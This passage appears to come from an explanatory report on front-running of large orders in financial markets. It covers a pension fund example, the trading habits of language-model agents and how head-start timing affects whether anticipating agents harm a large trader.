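Even an agent that traded ahead successfully would not necessarily harm its rival. In the pension fund example, the fund pays $0.10 above the starting price whether it faces no anticipators, one or ten, because they follow every purchase with an equal sale while the fund is buying. The ten careless anticipators lose $1 million between them. The fund would pay more if the anticipators kept their shares until it had finished buying.

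Language-model agents have habits that could push them toward or away from front-running. Ouyang and Sui's agents tended to sell shares that had risen and keep shares that had fallen, as many human investors do. If an agent bought ahead of a large purchase and the price rose, this habit would lead it to sell while the large trader still wanted shares. But the same agents also expected recent price rises to continue, which would encourage them to hold on or buy more. Nobody has measured which tendency would be stronger when the rise came from a single large order.

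A language-model agent that unwinds its position is less likely to harm an informed rival if it is slow. By the rough conversion used earlier, a five-minute head start on an 84-minute order gives a fast-noise ratio of 0.06, below Xu and Cheng's threshold of 0.155. A 15-minute head start, matching the shortest schedule in Barton and colleagues' second system, gives 0.18, just above the threshold. A longer head start also helps an uninformed rival.

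When the order is the combined trades of many small agents, any loss falls on thousands of customers. None of them can disguise the total by randomising their own trades, but their broker could make it harder to front-run by staggering when the agents check the market.
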